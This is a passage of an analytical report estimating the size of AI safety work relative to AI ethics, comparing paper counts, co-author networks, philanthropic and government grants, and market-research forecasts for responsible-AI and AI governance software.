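Roytburg and Miller applied both labels, safety and ethics, to one collection of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning and AI in general, and five cover natural language processing. The other three are the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT and a smaller one on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442.

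A paper counted as purely safety if it matched only safety keywords, purely ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. Each author was labelled the same way, based on all their papers in the collection.

| | Purely safety | Purely ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| Authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

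In this collection, adding the purely ethics papers to the purely safety papers roughly doubles the total, which contradicts the claim that ethics work makes the field orders of magnitude larger. The whole collection, including mixed papers, is 2.2 times the size of its purely safety part, or 1.8 times the size of its safety part if the mixed papers count as safety.

The ratios depend somewhat on which conferences were included. AIES and FAccT, which exist to publish ethics research, supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while no conference in the collection is devoted to AI safety alone. If all 1,349 were purely ethics papers, removing them would reduce the two ratios to 1.8 and 1.5. But the collection also leaves out law reviews, philosophy journals and the social sciences, where a lot of AI ethics appears, as well as the preprints and company reports that safety researchers rely on. The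 doubling has been shown only for computer-science conferences.

Roytburg and Miller found 2,046 papers on either subject at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. This gives a rough idea of how large the tracker's total would be with fairness and explainability included, which the tracker doesn't show. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 576 safety papers at these conferences from 2020 to 2024. Roytburg and Miller's collection also includes ICLR 2025 and has 5,120 more papers overall. If 6.1% of the extra papers were about safety, which is the tracker's share for 2025, the comparable safety count would be about 890. The combined count is 2.3 times as large, though some of the difference must come from Roytburg and Miller's broader idea of safety.

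The factor could be much higher under a stricter definition that included only the eight topics in the tracker most obviously connected with extreme risk, such as scheming, control, tests for dangerous capabilities, and oversight of systems that people cannot easily check. Those topics have 305 papers, or 13% of the safety class. If the same share of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers qualified, about 380 would be left, and adding the ethics papers would multiply that number by about nine. The factor can therefore get close to ten, but only if the definition excludes interpretability and most alignment research. McAleese's tally includes both, and hardly anyone in the field would accept a definition without them.

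### What the keywords miss

Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword lists on 225 papers that they had sorted by hand. The lists caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They added the language model because of these false positives. A sample of 120 of the model's decisions closely matched those of two human annotators, so 6,442 is probably a fair count of papers that belong to one field or the other.

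The division between the fields is less reliable, because the final labels still depend on the keywords. The safety list includes general terms such as "testing", "validation" and "human feedback". The ethics list includes "AI governance" and "AI regulation", which also occur in many papers about extreme risk. An abstract about unfair loan decisions that used the word "validation" but none of the ethics terms would count as purely safety, even after the language model had correctly classified it as relevant.

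Explainability is an example of how much the counts depend on such lists. Roytburg and Miller put "explainability" among the safety keywords and "transparency" among the ethics ones. The makers of the conference tracker group explainability with truthfulness, outside safety, while ETO's analysts count it as safety. If Roytburg and Miller moved "explainability" to the ethics list, their safety count would fall and their ethics count would rise, so the totals of 2,874 and 2,959 might no longer be nearly equal, even with the same papers in the collection.

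### Topics that belong to both fields

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also have almost equal numbers, 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The size of the ethics set was determined by what two conferences had published up to July 2025, which was 833 papers at AIES and 937 at FAccT. The safety set has 383 papers from the authors' earlier review and 1,397 from 35 hand-picked groups and some individual researchers. Its size depended on whose work they chose to search, and ten more laboratories would have made it larger, so the similar totals do not confirm Roytburg and Miller's result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the risk of selection bias and do not present the totals as a measure of relative size.

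Counting by venue also gives slightly different results from counting by content. Roytburg and Miller's filters rejected 124 of the 1,473 AIES and FAccT papers, about 8%, as belonging to neither field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted everything in the proceedings except talk and workshop proposals as ethics.

Their main contribution is a map of topics. One of the two authors read every title and abstract and assigned up to three categories of risk or remedy, first from a list made for the paper's own field and then from a combined list. The fields overlapped where papers from one fitted categories made for the other, but some subjects appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics researchers often work with the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do, and they study labour conditions, environmental harm, and whether someone can appeal against an automated decision.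 Only the safety papers dealt with systems that improve themselves or with models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer.

Other subjects appeared in both sets, usually with different aims. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers want explanations so that people can understand a decision and hold someone responsible when it goes wrong, while safety researchers want to see inside a model so that they can prevent failures. Both fields study unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, and deliberate misuse. When they study systems used on data that differ from the training data, safety researchers are more likely to measure the loss of performance, while ethics researchers are more likely to measure the loss of fairness.

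The counts become arbitrary on these shared topics. ETO's analysts would probably include a paper on whether a hiring model stays fair when the pool of applicants changes as safety research, while the makers of the 2026 tracker would probably class it under ethics and fairness. Roytburg and Miller would class it as mixed if the abstract used the terms "distributional shift" and "algorithmic fairness". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would class it as an ethics paper if it had appeared at FAccT.

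The overlap between safety and ethics papers may be growing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the two groups year by year. The two groups of papers became more alike over time, mostly because safety papers came to resemble the average ethics paper. They warn that AI writing tools, which make all scientific prose sound more similar, may account for part of the recent change.

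The "safety" side of these comparisons also includes a good deal of work that Hilton would have called indirect. The papers in their safety set most often discuss risks from badly specified systems, including poor modelling choices and models fitted too closely to one dataset, and the most common remedies concern robustness. Weapons development and political destabilisation are among the less common subjects.

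### From papers to people

Roytburg and Miller count 9,634 purely safety authors, about 16 times the roughly 600 technical FTEs in McAleese's tally. This gap exists without counting any ethics researchers. Some of it comes from Roytburg and Miller's broader definition of safety, but much of it comes from the difference in units. McAleese counts year-round jobs at one date, while Roytburg and Miller count anyone whose name appeared on a relevant paper at any time in almost six years, including, for example, a student who helped with one experiment in 2021 and has since left the field.

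The effect of the unit is clearest within the collection, where the definition stays the same. Of the 9,634 purely safety authors, 8,401 have only one paper in it. Requiring two papers leaves 1,233, a nearly eightfold reduction, which is still about twice McAleese's technical total. By comparison, including ethics authors multiplies the full list of purely safety authors by 2.1.

For people with at least two papers, the effect of the boundary depends heavily on how the mixed group is counted, because it makes up just over half of them. The broad count is 3.7 times the purely safety group, but only 1.3 times as large if mixed authors also count as safety researchers. One mixed paper, or one ethics paper among ten on safety, is enough to make someone a mixed author, so the group's size doesn't show that half of the regular authors work equally in both fields. People who publish more also have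 more chances to become mixed authors. Weighting each person by relevance would address this. Each author's score could supply the weight, since it records the share of their keyword matches that came from the safety list, but the published table only sorts people into three groups.

### How separate the two groups are

If the same people wrote both safety and ethics papers, adding the two groups together would count many of them twice. To examine this, Roytburg and Miller linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1%. It would be near 50% if two groups of about equal size mixed at random, so the separation is real. Homophily rose to 90.7% when they removed the 400 people with the most co-authors.

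The paper goes further than its method allows when it says that 83.1% of collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. Under its definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the shared paper would change the label of at least one of them. Any links between the groups must therefore involve mixed authors. The published percentages also fit a calculation with only two groups, so the paper must have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other by a rule it does not explain. The 83.1% is best read as a division between people who lean towards safety and people who lean towards ethics.

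According to Roytburg and Miller's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections bridging safety and ethics research, but the results behind this figure are about authors. The two researchers traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 5% of authors, roughly 230 people, were on 88.1% of them. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. So the concentration mostly reflects a few prolific people connecting the network as a whole, rather than anything particular to these two fields.

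The same caution applies to the authors' conclusion that the connection is fragile. Removing the 100 best-connected people reduced the share of chains that ran through the top 1% from 58% to zero, but it did the same with shuffled labels.

Measured by distance, the two groups of researchers are also less separate than the homophily figure suggests. Within five links, Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. They could connect 23.6% of pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. An ethics researcher in this network is thus slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

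## Grants and government programmes

Grants show who funds work outside companies and ordinary university budgets. Counting AI ethics as part of the field roughly doubles the number of papers but adds much less to grant funding, because grants for narrow AI safety have grown very quickly since 2024 and known grants for AI ethics have not kept up.

### Spending on narrow AI safety

McAleese, who compiled the staff tally, also wrote the usual reference on funding, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. It covers research on reducing risks from advanced AI, and he states that he did not intend to measure spending on fairness, privacy, ethics or disinformation. In January 2025 he put the total for 2024 at $111.2 million. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $63.6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes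 Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $13.2 million, the US National Science Foundation $10 million, an OpenAI grant programme $9.9 million, and smaller funds the rest. The total excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

McAleese's figure for Open Philanthropy was probably much too low. The foundation, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024, 2.6 times McAleese's figure. He worked from a public database that may have lacked recent or unpublished grants, and the foundation's total also covers security and "fieldbuilding" (efforts to bring people into the field). Putting $168 million into his table raises the 2024 total to about $216 million.

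The best source for later years is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of funders compiled in mid-2026 from public information, and from guesses where there was none. The table below uses the bulletin's figures, except for Coefficient's 2025 figure, which comes from Coefficient itself.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
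| SFF | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact | $0 | $24M |
| **Total** | **$492M** | **$1,530M** |

The best figure for the last full year is therefore about $500 million, and funders are on course to commit about $1.5 billion in 2026. The table omits two small funds for which the bulletin has only rough guesses, totalling $13 million. It also omits the OpenAI Foundation, which may give $250 million in 2026 for "AI resilience". That category includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models, and nobody has published how the money is divided among them.

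Coefficient's $351 million covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. It excludes biosecurity, which received another $65 million. It may also exclude AI policy, which the foundation funds but does not mention in its description. The bulletin's figure for the same year is $400 million, taken from public grants in two of Coefficient's funds. One of these funds covers catastrophic risks generally, which probably explains part of the difference.

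Some money may appear in the table twice. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, and *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than its main one, across all its causes. But even if every dollar from Longview and Manifund also appeared in another row, the 2025 total would still be $426 million. The SFF figure is probably a little too high, because it seems to include the fund's grants for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 89 organisations that the fund recommended by cause, with one or two causes for each, and found that about 86% of the $34 million total went to AI. Counting only that share, about $29 million, would lower the table's 2025 total by $6 million.

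The 2026 total is much less certain. The bulletin's compiler doubled the growth in Longview's published total over the first half of the year. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, but many of its grants last for years. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If Coefficient's typical grant lasts two years and it pays half each year, it will pay out about $675 million in 2026 rather than $1 billion, and the total for all funders will be about $1.2 billion.

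Forecasts contain far larger sums. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from another analyst's estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in potential giving, and models how much of it could reach "strict AI safety" after donors sell their assets and choose between causes. These sums are what donors could give, so they don't belong in a count of current spending.

### Money for ethics and the public interest

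Nobody seems to keep a comparable list of funders for AI ethics. The largest known commitment is $500 million over five years from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced it in October 2025. The commitment averages $100 million a year, which is less than Coefficient's largest single AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution.

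The coalition covers democracy, education, culture, work and security, a wider range than AI ethics as usually understood. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists the first recipients from its pooled fund. The AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology each received $500,000 and clearly belong in a count of AI ethics. Kinfolk Tech received the same amount for work on art and collective memory, as did the Pulitzer Center for helping journalists report on AI. McAleese's tally of AI safety staff includes AI Now as one of four ethics organisations, so its staff are counted under AI safety even though its new grant would be counted under AI ethics.

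Outsiders can trace only a small part of the $500 million pledge so far. The pooled fund's $18 million includes $10 million for an open call that had not yet begun. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* describes further grants that support the coalition's aims. There may be many more, because each member can count its own grants towards the pledge, but checking would mean going through ten foundations' records.

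An earlier pledge is even harder to convert into a yearly figure. In November 2023 ten foundations promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* gives no period for the money, and Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition, Vice President Harris to Support Public Interest AI* (2023) describes grants "in the coming years". According to MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest*, the members were "already investing" the money, so some of it was probably not new. Spending $200 million over three years would come to about $67 million a year, and over five years $40 million. Six of the ten foundations later joined Humanity AI, so adding the two pledges could count the same grants twice.

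The US government has funded fairness research in partnership with Amazon. In Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021), an NSF official said that each partner intended to provide about $10 million over the three years of the Fairness in AI programme, a combined total of about $6.7 million a year. In its last call for proposals, NSF (2021) asked for computer-science research on bias, transparency, explanation and accountability, but directed work centred on differential privacy (a mathematical way to limit what data reveal about any one person) to a different programme.

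It is easy to overestimate or underestimate the programme's funding from its published figures. According to NSF, the 2022 winners would receive up to $9.5 million, but the call allowed projects to last three years, which would spread the money out to about $3.2 million a year. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that its list of awards shows only NSF's share, so a total based on that list would leave out Amazon's money. NSF has since archived the programme.

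NSF's safety and fairness programmes allow a rare comparison within one agency. The safety programme offered $20 million over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy, for research on subjects such as robustness and interpretability. At $10 million a year, it was 50% larger than the fairness programme. Excluding outside partners' contributions, NSF was paying about $7.5 million a year for safety and $3.3 million for fairness. The years differ, and NSF also funded both subjects outside these programmes, but the government's dedicated funding for fairness was no larger than its dedicated funding for safety.

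### The ratio of ethics grants to safety grants

The table below shows the ratio of yearly ethics grants to yearly narrow safety grants. The ethics column includes only the two coalitions because the NSF programme had finished making awards by 2024.

| Comparison | Ethics grants per year | Narrow safety grants per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, with the 2023 pledge spread over three years | $67M | $216M | 0.31 |
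| 2025, with Humanity AI at its yearly average | $100M | $492M | 0.20 |
| 2026, with safety commitments as announced | $100M | $1,530M | 0.07 |
| 2026, with Coefficient's grants spread over two years | $100M | $1,205M | 0.08 |
| 2026, lowest | $28M | $1,780M | 0.02 |
| 2026, highest | $167M | $1,036M | 0.16 |

The fourth row is the fairest for 2026 because it spreads the largest ethics and safety commitments over time. The lowest ratio counts only the $28 million in grants announced by Humanity AI's pooled fund and MacArthur, and compares it with funding from every safety funder, including the OpenAI Foundation. The highest assumes that the 2023 pledge is still running and doesn't overlap with Humanity AI, and spreads Coefficient's grants over three years. Adding the known ethics grants therefore raises the 2026 total by about 8%, with a range of 2% to 16%.

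Mistakenly counting the whole 2023 pledge as one year's giving would reverse the result from the same sources. Dividing the pledge by McAleese's $111 million gives 1.8, which would suggest that ethics had almost twice as much money as safety.

The ratio covers only grants that a funder or coalition has labelled and announced. Most researchers who wrote the ethics papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection did not need a grant from Humanity AI. Universities employ many of them, and general research budgets pay for much of the work. Individual foundations also fund ethics outside the two coalitions. But for ethics grants to match safety grants in 2026, the table would have to omit about $1.1 billion a year in ethics grants, eleven times Humanity AI's yearly average. University spending on ethics might be that large, but a count that included it would also have to include university spending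 on safety. McAleese cites a rough estimate that academic work, even after a heavy discount for relevance, contributes about as much to AI safety as the effective altruism movement, whose donors supply most of the safety grants above.

### The British and American institutes

Governments have paid for work on AI safety and fairness, and have also changed the boundary between them. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would instead cover risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He assigned bias to other work in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways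 of reducing discrimination by AI, and programmes on AI assurance.

The institute's new name probably led few people to change jobs. Fortune (2025) quoted its chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that it had focused on security from the start. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle also said that its work would not change. The Ada Lovelace Institute was among the critics of the change. McAleese's tally, made seven months later, lists 75 FTE at the renamed institute, and the new name is no reason to alter that number.

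The statement on bias affects which budgets belong in each count. A broad count of British government spending now has to add the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the assurance work separately, and Kyle's letter gives no budget for either. A narrow count can leave both out and keep most of the institute. It would exclude the new criminal misuse team announced in the letter, because fraud and child abuse, though serious, are present harms.

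Whether government money is counted affects estimates of the field's size more than the institute's name does. The institute began as a taskforce with £100 million. One reader of McAleese's overview counted this as $20 million for 2024 but acknowledged that it was unclear how many years the money covered. McAleese left it out of his table, and adding the reader's figure would have raised his total by 18%.

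In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute, sent a revised agreement to the institute's consortium of outside partners. Citing Wired, Smith (2025) reports in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* that NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* goes further, saying that partner scientists were instructed to remove the terms from their objectives. Neither account establishes that any partner stopped a project.

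The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its consortium, which started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners, kept "safety" in its name until the end of May 2026. It is now the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with innovation and adoption among its goals and six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI (The National, 2026). NIST said some of the earlier work would continue. A count based on names would have dropped about 200 organisations that week, but membership was already a poor measure of the field because joining a consortium does not commit a company to employing anyone on safety.

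### The International AI Safety Reports

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, has narrowed its subject but kept its name. The first edition (Bengio, 2025) has full sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Going by its table of contents, these sections take up 29 of the 96 pages in the chapter on risks, or 30%. Bias and privacy account for 13 of those pages, and another section covers technical methods for protecting privacy.

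The second edition leaves these sections out. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that after extensive consultation they narrowed the report's scope from that of the 2025 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) found only a brief treatment of discrimination. Bengio and colleagues want the report to complement other assessments that cover fairness and privacy, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel. A broad count of international scientific advice on AI would therefore have to include that panel as well as the safety report, which in 2025 covered much of the same material by itself.

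The 2026 edition still covers much more than a narrow definition of AI safety would include. Loss of control, the topic closest to traditional concerns about existential risk, takes up 8 of the 52 pages on risks, a larger share than the 10 of 96 the year before. The chapter also covers scams, jobs and the effect of AI on people's ability to think for themselves. The number of experts involved rose slightly, from 96 to more than 100, so counting contributors would suggest a growing field even though the report now covers fewer subjects.

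## Market-research figures for responsible AI

Market-research firms estimate how much businesses spend on responsible-AI products. MarketsandMarkets' estimate for 2025 is $1.92 billion, about four times the known grants for narrow AI safety that year, so anyone who uses it to measure the AI safety field will conclude that the field is large and well funded. The firms' estimates are unaudited. They publish the totals and growth rates for free, mostly to advertise reports that cost around $4,000 each, but don't include the vendor sales behind the totals in the free material.

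### How the forecasts work

A market-size report estimates what vendors earn in a year from one category of software and services, then projects that total at a constant growth rate. The Business Research Company's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Global Market Report 2026* defines the total in unusual detail, counting what the makers of a product receive from customers or distributors but excluding later resales. It also counts revenue from "sales, grants, or donations". A foundation's grant to a company for a bias-testing tool could therefore appear both in this market and in a count of grants. The phrase is probably boilerplate, though, since the company uses the same sentence in other reports.

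The projection uses the formula for compound growth, where n is the number of years:

final value = starting value × (1 + yearly growth rate)ⁿ

Knowledge Sourcing's *Responsible AI Market* (2025) forecasts sales of $2.72 billion in 2030, with growth of 20.13% a year from 2025. The firm's published figure for 2025, about $1.09 billion, is consistent with this forecast, because five years of growth at that rate multiplies the market by about 2.50 (1.2013⁵). This consistency is not evidence that customers spent $1.09 billion.

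Forecasts of the market's size depend more on the growth rate than on the starting figure. Stratistics MRC's *Responsible AI Market Forecasts to 2032* starts from $1.37 billion in 2025 and assumes growth of 50.4% a year, which would bring the market to about $10.5 billion in 2030. With the same starting figure and Knowledge Sourcing's growth rate, the market would reach only $3.4 billion.

The table below adds forecasts from Cervicorn Consulting's *Responsible AI Market*, NextMSC's *Responsible AI Market Analysis & Forecast*, and a separate Stratistics report, *Responsible AI Solutions Market Forecasts to 2034*.

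| Publisher | Starting figure | Last forecast | Yearly growth | Market in 2030 | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Sourcing | $1.09B in 2025 | $2.72B in 2030 | 20.1% | $2.7B | Software and services |
| Stratistics MRC | $1.37B in 2025 | $23.8B in 2032 | 50.4% | $10.5B (calculated) | Software and services |
| Cervicorn | $1.42B in 2025 | $68.9B in 2035 | 47.6% | $9.9B (calculated) | Software and services, including uses in fraud detection and personalisation |
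| NextMSC | $1.58B in 2025 | $10.3B in 2030 | 45.3% | $10.3B | Controls such as bias testing, monitoring and compliance tools |
| Stratistics MRC, "solutions" | $2.29B in 2026 | $45.6B in 2034 | 45.3% | $10.2B (calculated) | Platforms and services |
| MarketsandMarkets | $1.92B in 2025 | $17.3B in 2032 | 37% | $9.3B (calculated) | Governance, monitoring, bias audits, guardrails and security testing |
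| The Business Research Company | $1.96B in 2025 | $10.2B in 2030 | 39% | $10.2B | Software, hardware and services |

The published figures for 2025 range from $1.09 billion to $1.96 billion, a factor of 1.8. For 2030, the highest forecast is almost four times the lowest, but every publisher except Knowledge Sourcing forecasts between $9 billion and $11 billion, because those with lower starting figures generally expect faster growth.

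Some of these forecasts may not be independent, though their agreement could be real. Stratistics' "solutions" report and NextMSC both use a growth rate of 45.3%. Dividing Stratistics' 2026 figure by 1.453 gives $1.58 billion for 2025, exactly the figure NextMSC published. Two firms that added up vendors' sales separately would be unlikely to agree so closely on both numbers. One may have relied on the other, or both on an older forecast, so the seven rows are weaker evidence than seven separate studies would be.

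### What the totals include

MarketsandMarkets gives the clearest list of products. Its market consists of software for:

- setting AI policies and recording whether systems follow them
- checking the statistical models that banks and other firms rely on
- auditing systems for bias
- monitoring systems in use
- blocking forbidden outputs from chatbots, with filters known as guardrails
- attacking systems to find their weaknesses
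- finding AI that employees use without their company's knowledge

The $1.92 billion estimate excludes general compliance software and ordinary tools for developing AI. Policy software earns the most and guardrails are growing fastest, but the firm's public summary gives no dollar figure for any of the seven categories, so bias auditing could account for a third of the total or a twentieth.

The firm probably settled on a world total and then divided it among regions. It puts North America at $768 million, Europe at $576 million, Asia Pacific at $422 million and the rest of the world at $154 million. To the nearest million, these are 40%, 30%, 22% and 8% of the total. Sales added up country by country would hardly ever produce such round shares.

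In Cervicorn's breakdown by application, regulatory compliance and reporting is the largest category, with 22.4% of sales. Fraud detection accounts for 18.9% and customer experience and personalisation for 12.1%, a combined $440 million of the $1.42 billion. A broad count of AI safety would include software that explains why a bank's fraud detector flagged a payment, but not the fraud detector itself, and Cervicorn does not make clear which of them it counts. Recruitment, which New York City's bias-audit law covers, accounts for 6.5%, or about $92 million.

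It is also unclear how the publishers treat the large AI companies. Stratistics and The Business Research Company both list OpenAI and Anthropic among the major companies. They cannot be counting all of those companies' sales, because customers spent $15.5 billion on AI models in 2025, according to the technology research firm Gartner (2026), which is several times any of the responsible-AI totals. If the publishers count some share of the sales, such as the value of a model's safety training, they do not say how they chose it. The Business Research Company also includes hardware, such as secure computing and data-storage equipment, which few people would think of as work on AI safety.

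### Eight markets from one publisher

The most serious inconsistency is between two estimates from the same firm, The Business Research Company. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Platform Global Market Report 2026* puts sales of responsible-AI platforms at $2.93 billion in 2025, but the company puts the whole responsible-AI market, which should include platforms, at $1.96 billion. The platform estimate is 49% larger than the estimate for the whole market, and it is still larger in the company's forecasts for 2030.

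The company sells similar reports on documentation tools, bias-audit platforms, AI ethics, ethics advisory services, AI in digital ethics and AI governance.

| Market, as The Business Research Company defines it | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | $1.96B | $10.15B |
| Responsible-AI platforms | $2.93B | $11.70B |
| Responsible-AI documentation tools | $1.92B | $6.39B |
| Responsible-AI bias-audit platforms | $1.64B | $5.68B |
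| AI ethics | $1.94B | $6.52B |
| AI ethics advisory services | $1.69B | $5.44B |
| AI in digital ethics | $3.26B | $11.07B |
| AI governance | $0.42B | $2.63B |
| **Mistaken total** | **$15.76B** | **$59.58B** |

Adding the rows gives $15.76 billion for 2025, eight times the company's own figure for responsible AI. The total is meaningless because the same sale can belong in several rows. Suppose a bank pays $300,000 for software that tests its credit model for bias, documents the results and monitors the model in use. The sale fits the definitions of responsible AI, platforms, documentation tools, bias-audit platforms and AI ethics, so adding those five markets would count it as $1.5 million. The vendor lists also overlap. Fairly AI, a small specialist, appears in the reports on responsible AI as a whole, on platforms and on documentation tools.

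Double-counting is a reason not to add the reports' figures together, but it can't explain why the estimate for platforms is larger than the estimate for the whole market that contains them. A difference in scope might explain it. The platform report lists general AI companies such as C3.ai and H2O.ai, which the whole-market report doesn't list, so it may include more of their ordinary software. But the whole-market report explicitly includes platforms, bias detection, audit systems and consulting, and its definition seems to cover nearly everything in the platform report. The Business Research Company's reports can therefore be cited for either a high or a low estimate of the responsible-AI market.

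Technavio's estimates are also inconsistent. Its *AI Ethics In Business Market Size 2025-2029* forecasts growth of $1.6 billion between 2024 and 2029, at 29.5% a year, which implies a market of about $0.6 billion in 2024 and $0.8 billion in 2025. Technavio treats governance platforms as a main category within this market, yet its *AI Governance Tools Market Analysis, Size, and Forecast 2026-2030* (2026) implies that sales of governance tools alone were $1.1 billion in 2025. Technavio may have revised its view between the reports, which would be reasonable in a fast-growing market. Its headline figures are also easy to misread as annual market sizes, because the $1.6 billion and the governance report's $6.98 billion are increases in sales over five years.

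Some of the mistakes in these reports suggest that nobody checked them closely. In a press release, The Business Research Company forecasts that the AI governance market will reach $2.63 billion in 2030 and also that it will "surpass $3 billion" that year. Its platform report says that Cisco bought Robust Intelligence to protect AI models, but then describes Robust Intelligence as a provider of software for client bookings and payments, apparently confusing it with another business. The contents list of MarketPublishers' *Global AI Bias Audit Services Market 2026* includes the heading "Classification of Backgammon Games by Type", presumably left over from a report on backgammon. These errors don't prove that the totals are wrong, but publishers that missed them may not have checked their vendor revenues carefully either.

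### Forecasts for AI governance software

AI governance software keeps an inventory of a company's AI systems, assesses their risks, and collects evidence that they comply with laws and internal policies. This category is narrower than responsible AI, but estimates of its market size are no closer together. The better-known research firms Gartner and Forrester have both published forecasts for it.

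Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), published in February, forecast spending on these platforms at $492 million in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast $275 million for 2026, 44% less than in February. The August forecast was a 77.4% increase on the year before, which implies about $155 million in 2025. Part of the drop between forecasts may come from a change in how Gartner divides the market, since the August forecast counts governance as one segment of spending on "securing AI".

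Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts $15.8 billion in 2030, roughly sixteen times Gartner's figure. Working backwards at that compound annual growth rate (CAGR) gives about $4.3 billion for 2025. Smaller firms' estimates mostly fall between Forrester's and Gartner's. 360iResearch's *AI Governance Market by Component* forecasts growth of only 7.63% a year, and IT-Online reports a Grand View Research forecast of $3.59 billion by 2033.

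| Publisher | AI governance in 2025 | AI governance in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | $0.16B (calculated) | over $1B (February forecast) |
| Grand View Research | $0.31B (calculated) | $1.4B (calculated) |
| The Business Research Company | $0.42B | $2.6B |
| Technavio | $1.1B (calculated) | $8.1B (calculated) |
| 360iResearch | $1.2B (calculated) | $1.7B |
| Forrester | $4.3B (calculated) | $15.8B |

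Forrester's figure for 2025 is 27 times Gartner's, so the two firms were clearly measuring different things. Forrester expects tools for data, privacy and cybersecurity to merge with AI governance, so it may count much software that Gartner puts in other categories. The firms' wider categories of AI software also differ. Forrester says governance will be 7% of AI software spending in 2030, which implies a total of about $226 billion, but Gartner already put AI software at $283 billion in 2025.

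Gartner's August forecast may also explain the responsible-AI totals. Its "securing AI" category covers governance platforms as well as software that protects AI applications from attack, controls how employees use AI, and manages the traffic between companies and AI models. Gartner's growth rates imply that the whole category was worth about $1.55 billion in 2025, close to the middle of the responsible-AI estimates. MarketsandMarkets includes guardrails, attack testing and the discovery of unauthorised AI in its total of $1.92 billion, which is plausible if most of it is security software. In that case, little of the money pays for work on fairness or explanation, and many of the products protect companies from hackers and careless employees, not the people their AI systems affect.

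### Comparison with spending on narrow AI safety

Known grants for narrow AI safety came to about $492 million in 2025. MarketsandMarkets' figure for responsible AI, $1.92 billion, is 3.9 times as much, and adding the two would make the broad total 4.9 times the narrow one. Knowledge Sourcing's figure is 2.2 times the safety grants, and Gartner's figure for governance platforms is less than a third of them.

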